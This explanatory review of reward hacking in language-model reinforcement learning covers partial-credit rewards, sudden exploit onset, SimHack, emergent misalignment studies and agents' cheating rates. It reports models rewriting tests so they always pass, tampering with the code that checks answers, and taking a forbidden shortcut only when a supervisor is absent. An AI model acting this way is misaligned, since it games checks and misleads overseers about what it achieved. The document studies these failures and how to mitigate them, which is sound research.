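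One compromise is to give less reward for partial success. *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models for programming contests, squares the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so a program that passes half of them earns a quarter of the full reward. In the example with two requirements, lowering the half-right reward from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the half-right answers' growth advantage from 16-fold to about 7-fold.

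### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is most useful when the policy never succeeds at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria, in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured patterns they carry. The model had to write its solutions in a programming language invented for the experiment. Before training, it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

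With all-or-nothing rewards, the model made no progress because every answer scored zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of answers fully correct. Sun and colleagues then used this partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to all-or-nothing rewards. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

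The warm-up apparently made full solutions just common enough for training to find them. With partial credit alone, the model would have kept writing programs that passed only some tests, and with all-or-nothing rewards from the start, it would have had nothing to learn from. The long flat stretch was a shoulder, a plateau that leads to further improvement, and a developer who stopped after 300 steps of the second stage would have wrongly concluded that training had failed.

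Partial credit made much less difference to models that could already solve many of the training problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three language models trained on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps. The table shows the average share of test problems solved, first with one attempt and then with at least one success in 16:

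| Model and algorithm | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 57.6% | 40.9% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 58.8% | 40.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% / 30.5% | 22.8% / 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these settings, but the advantage disappeared later. With 16 attempts, partial credit was slightly worse in every setting. Switching to all-or-nothing rewards after 256 steps, much as Sun and colleagues had done, also gave no clear improvement over using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

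Both rewards led to similar results, so these models did not get trapped on half-right programs. Li and colleagues found that partially correct programs instead pulled training in conflicting directions. For 392 problems where none of the model's 16 answers was fully correct, they found that one update using partial credit would barely change the probability of a known correct program.

In one example, a program used an unsuitable brute-force method but passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another used the right approach but failed every test because of a small mistake. Partial credit made the first program more likely and the second less likely, although the second was closer to a correct solution. Li and colleagues had a language model classify each failed program as fixable or fundamentally wrong. In 57% of the 392 problems, the update made at least one fundamentally wrong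 program more likely and at least one fixable program less likely.

Partial credit can work better if the requirements are separate. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained a model to follow several instructions at once and scored its answers against a learned checklist, with credit for each item. The model became substantially better at following instructions, although the gains depended on the quality of the checklist and of the model that applied it. Meeting a length limit usually remains useful while a model learns to include a keyword, but the model may have to abandon a brute-force program before it can write a correct one.

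### A revised measure of accuracy

The classification of errors also suggests a better way to choose a reward model for training. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalise a wrong ranking if the inferior output's proxy reward is below the average for the policy's answers. Training would make such an output rarer anyway, so the mistake is unlikely to matter.

Suppose the policy's answers score 2 on average, and a reward model gives a good answer 1.2 and a bad one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the bad answer scored 2.5, both measures would count the ranking as an error. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy, so it can differ between language models even when the reward model is the same.

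They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four language models, training each language model three times with each reward model. A separate reward model supplied the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely produces brought no consistent improvement.

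For both Llama models, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also raised true reward most. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have given up 26% of the largest possible gain for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 18% for the 1-billion-parameter one. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same reward model scored highest on both measures. For OLMo, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was slightly worse than the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

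Neither measure predicted the worst failure, which came from a reward model called internlm2-1_8b-reward. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, close to the middle of the group, and it raised OLMo's true reward more than any other reward model did. Its harm-aware accuracy with the smaller Llama was also unremarkable, at 85.0%, but training that Llama with it lowered true reward by 1.9 points, while every other reward model raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. When a GPT model compared answers from before and after this training, it chose the new ones only 0.9% of the time.

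## Sudden jumps: from game environments to coding agents

Some proxies look safe until a policy is capable enough, or has trained for long enough, to exploit them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of varying ability on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. On five of the proxies, larger agents earned less true reward, and on four of those the drop was sudden.

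### Four environments and nine proxies

In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day. In the glucose environment, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden? |
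|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | – |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
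| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also varied three other abilities, each in one environment. Longer training in Riverraid first raised true reward and then lowered it. The table still lists that proxy as harmless, apparently because the table reflects only model size. More precise control of the cars lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same. More frequent COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

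Greater ability sometimes increased the true reward. When the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger agents flew better, lasted longer and scored more game points, which were the true reward.

### The car that never merges

The clearest jump came from the proxy that rewards average speed, in a task where an automated car waits on a ramp to join a highway. Smaller policies merge the car, which slows the other cars slightly, while larger policies stop it on the ramp permanently.

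Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has 1,000 metres to travel:

| | The car merges | The car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the tenth car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (proxy) | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Average commute after ten minutes | 50 s | 96 s and rising |

A stopped car can remove only its own contribution to the average speed, because speed cannot drop below zero, but its commute time can grow without limit.

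There is probably a dip between the two strategies, like the one between positions 6 and 10 in the row of eleven. A car that merged very slowly would hold up everyone behind it and score worse than one that merged normally or stopped permanently. A policy would then have to switch directly from one strategy to the other, so a gradual increase in ability could change its behaviour abruptly.

In most cases, the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, both early in training and at the end, so it was not obviously bad. The merging car was the exception, with a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a small trusted policy. The detectors based on average differences scored 53% and 55% on the merging car, where guessing scores 50%. A detector based on the range of differences scored 71% there but only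 57% on another traffic proxy.

### Why OpenAI's larger policy did not overshoot sooner

In OpenAI's study, by contrast, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence. The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has isolated the reason for their different results.

Gao and colleagues' larger policy was only five times the size of the smaller one. A jump could also lie below the range of sizes they tested. A very small traffic network may be unable to carry out the better-scoring strategy, whereas both language models could already write almost any answer that the reward model overrated. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds, and even the smallest found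 the exploits.

The studies also measured different things. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, while Pan and colleagues compared finished agents without measuring how far each had moved, so larger agents may have moved further. Finally, Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, which would smooth out jumps on individual ones, such as the riddle about holes and water. Each of Pan and colleagues' proxies had a single large fault, so one change in behaviour could shift the whole average.

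### How a steady process produces a jump

Pan and colleagues saw jumps when they compared separately trained agents. Researchers have since seen similar jumps within a single run of reinforcement learning on code. These jumps can happen without any sudden change in the training process.

Suppose a policy has two kinds of answer in the simplest softmax model. The exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If the exploit's probability is p, the difference between the two logits grows at the rate 2p(1 − p), and the exploit's probability therefore grows at the rate

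2p²(1 − p)².

| Exploit's share of answers | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 452 units |
| From 1% to 10% | 47 units |
| From 10% to 50% | 7 units |
| From 50% to 90% | 7 units |

A developer who read 100 answers at each step would expect to see less than one exploit per step for the first 452 units of time. That is nearly nine tenths of the time it takes for exploits to make up half of all answers. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the jump less sudden. In large groups, exploits still take about five times as long to rise from 0.1% to 10% of answers as they do to rise from 10% to 90%.

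Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by a company that provides AI training infrastructure, reports small experiments with this pattern. The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a writing task and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The word stayed rare at first, then spread to about half of the answers within roughly 20 steps. Words that were rarer at the start took longer to reach half of the answers. One that started in 7.8% of them took 11 steps, one that started in 1.6% took 18, and one that started in 0.3% took 45. "Tuesday", which started in 0.16%, was still rising at step 100, when it appeared in 47.7%.

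Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the word passed 50%. The variance of a yes-or-no reward, p(1 − p), is always highest when p is 50%, so the timing of the peak isn't evidence for a particular cause.

### Do exploits follow a plateau in honest progress?

Studies that record honest success and exploits separately have found that exploits can appear before any honest progress or after some. They often take over where honest progress is slow.

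Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. They deliberately gave the models permission to change the tests. The runs went through three phases, which recurred with five random seeds for each model:

| Steps | Main behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Many answers change the tests, but the program fails the new tests too |
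| 10–25 | The model mostly tries to solve the problems, with little success |
| From 25 | The model changes the tests so that they always pass, and this comes to dominate |

The attempts therefore came before the honest phase, and the successful exploits came after it. Wu and Tang then tested whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to cheating. When given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to exploits. The other solved fewer and still returned to them. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10, and exploits took over sooner at lower limits. This is the best evidence that scarce honest reward speeds up hacking, because the experiment changed the supply directly.

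The softmax formula explains part of this. Suppose honest solutions make up a share q of the answers and exploits a share p, and both earn a reward of 1. Their logits then grow at the rates

q(1 − p − q) and p(1 − p − q).

If exploits start at 1%, the honest logit grows twice as fast as the exploit's when honest solutions start at 2%, but half as fast on harder problems where they start at 0.5%. If the policy already solves 90% of the problems, an exploit's advantage is only 0.09, so it gains little.

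This formula leaves out another advantage of real exploits. Every programming problem needs its own solution, but the same exploit may work on all of them, so rewarding it on one problem can make it more likely on the rest.

Prime Intellect found that the secret word spread quickly when the writing task was impossible, as one would expect from Wu and Tang's results. But it also spread quickly when the task was already solved:

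| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers had the word |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions required | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest condition only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one condition required | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

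The two studies' results differ on easy tasks because their exploits are rewarded differently. In Wu and Tang's experiment, a program that cheats earns the same reward as one that works, so a model that already solves a problem gains nothing by cheating. In the other study, the secret word earns extra reward beyond that for the visible task, so once every answer meets the visible conditions, only the word distinguishes one answer from another.

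In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model has to reach a target number with arithmetic, but it can also tamper with the code that states or checks the problem. Researchers can calculate the true reward exactly, but the model never receives it. Some models turned to exploits when true reward levelled off. Others did so without a plateau, replacing correct solutions with exploits, so true reward fell as the cheating spread.

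Only two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six improved at the real task. For those six, Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, training the models on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model. They had kept every answer that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After this change, two of the six models cheated in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak of training, while one with 8 billion parameters hardly cheated.

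The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model cheated less than 20% of the time after training on data with 1.2% bad examples, or roughly 190. The same model cheated about 80% of the time when the set had only 2,000 examples and 100 of them (5%) were bad. Cheating also began earlier at higher shares.

### Exploits that come first

Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds are the clearest case of models learning an exploit before they learn the intended task. In one, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track, but the proxy rewards it for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models soon learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without this training scored 24 on the proxy and 48 on the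 true reward. Completing laps therefore earned only slightly more proxy reward than the exploit, so training put little pressure on the models to abandon it.

In another grid world, a supervisor punishes the model for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present. A model with 14 billion parameters reached a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25. True reward started near the bottom of the scale, so training raised it even though the model learned to take the shortcut. True reward stalled below what the best policy would earn, but it did not overshoot in the strict sense.

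A third grid world shows that a policy can stall in this way even when the proxy is the true reward. An agent has to reach a goal on an island and receives a small penalty for each step. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided further step penalties. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the goal instead, but this result was not consistent across random seeds.

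Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models' initial competence causes the problem. The models understand enough of the grid to find a nearby reward at once, and training reinforces going for it before they try the safe route. Neither crediting individual steps nor giving the models a longer memory of past moves helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A small entropy bonus changed little, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. But the training used groups of only four attempts, which will usually contain no example of a rare route, so it remains unclear whether larger groups would have found the safe one.

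### How predictable is the onset?

Exploits can also appear sooner with larger groups, which are more likely to include a rare one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports earlier exploits in runs with more answers per problem. Its 325 runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and produced more than 19 million answers, each labelled as correct, hacking or other.

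They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings varied widely. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits. That agrees with Wu and Tang's results.

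SimHack, their simulator, predicts the onset without training the model. For each problem it tracks how far training has shifted the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack. It draws simulated answers, calculates their advantages within the group, and updates these shifts by

Δ ← (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the existing shifts, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the answers drawn for all the problems in the batch, so a hack on one problem can spread to others. (The full version also smooths the updates over time.)

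After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the small model, the researchers used it to predict when hacking would begin in eight new training set-ups of the large model. The predicted median onset had an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. Five runs are a poor sample because the onset varies so much between runs. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders with a late predicted onset. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the share of honest correct answers before the onset was slightly higher.

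This makes the jump partly predictable, but only for known exploits. The simulator needs earlier runs with labelled hacks, and it covers new set-ups only if they use the same pool of problems.

### Anthropic's study and an open replication

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else changes when a model learns to cheat in programming environments from the company's own training. The researchers told the models about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through extra training on invented documents that described them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models that learned the exploits also behaved badly in tests unrelated to programming. Training on the documents alone had not caused this, so the change came during reinforcement learning.

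The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the procedure with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. A weaker KL penalty generally made them learn to cheat sooner. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

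The wider bad behaviour was much less consistent. In one Olmo run, the average rate across the tests was 12.8%, mostly because of a single test with a rate of 65%. The largest GPT-OSS model changed very little. In two of the four models, the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's study. The replication confirms that reinforcement learning reliably amplifies known exploits, but gives weaker support to the claim that cheating makes a model behave worse in general.

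Exploits are not always easy to produce. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another, and found that GPT-OSS models do so more readily after supervised training. But Qwen3 models did learn to cheat in the *SimHack* runs, and GPT-OSS models failed to in some of AISI's runs. The outcome evidently depends on the exploit and the training set-up as well as the model.

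### The direction of parameter updates

A jump in behaviour may also be visible in the parameters. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared a clean run with one that learned to cheat. They took the total change in each weight matrix since the start and split it into components,

W_t − W₀ = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

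ordered by size. The vector u₁ is the direction in which the largest component moves the layer's output. In the clean run, the similarity between this direction at step 20 and at step 80 was about 0.8 on average, where 1 means no change. In the cheating run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

This does not show that the change of direction caused the cheating. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the two checkpoints lie on either side of the jump. A model that has switched from solving problems to exploiting a loophole would probably have moved in a new direction whatever caused the switch.

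The method they built on this finding is more informative, because it intervenes in training. They first train briefly on clean worked examples and record the K main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole:

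| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Training that favours flat minima | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach the level typical of cheating within 400 steps. With K = 5 and K = 10, the model avoided cheating until about step 200. The projection therefore delayed the exploit considerably, but the table can't show whether true reward held up afterwards at K = 5 and K = 10. The batch settings imply about 95 steps per pass, so the table's last column stops at around step 190.

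Training with the projection reached a peak true reward at least as high as that of ordinary training, so the projection didn't simply slow down all learning. But it used clean examples, which the other methods did not. Deng, Huang and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

### Cheating rates in finished models

In 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often finished models cheat when they work as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

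| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

Even the lowest rate is not negligible. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan's target is very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and an agent with a rate of 4.1% would have a 98% chance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that cheating also occurred in every one of its capability evaluations.

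These rates don't show how a model came to cheat, or why it doesn't. A low rate could mean that training never rewarded an exploit, that the developer stopped before the jump, or that later training removed the behaviour. A high rate could come from reinforcement learning or from bad examples in earlier training, as in *Countdown-Code*. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of the whole run. In one of AISI's Olmo runs, the model learned to cheat, collapsed until it earned almost no reward, and then learned to cheat again more robustly, so a test during the collapse would have found little cheating.
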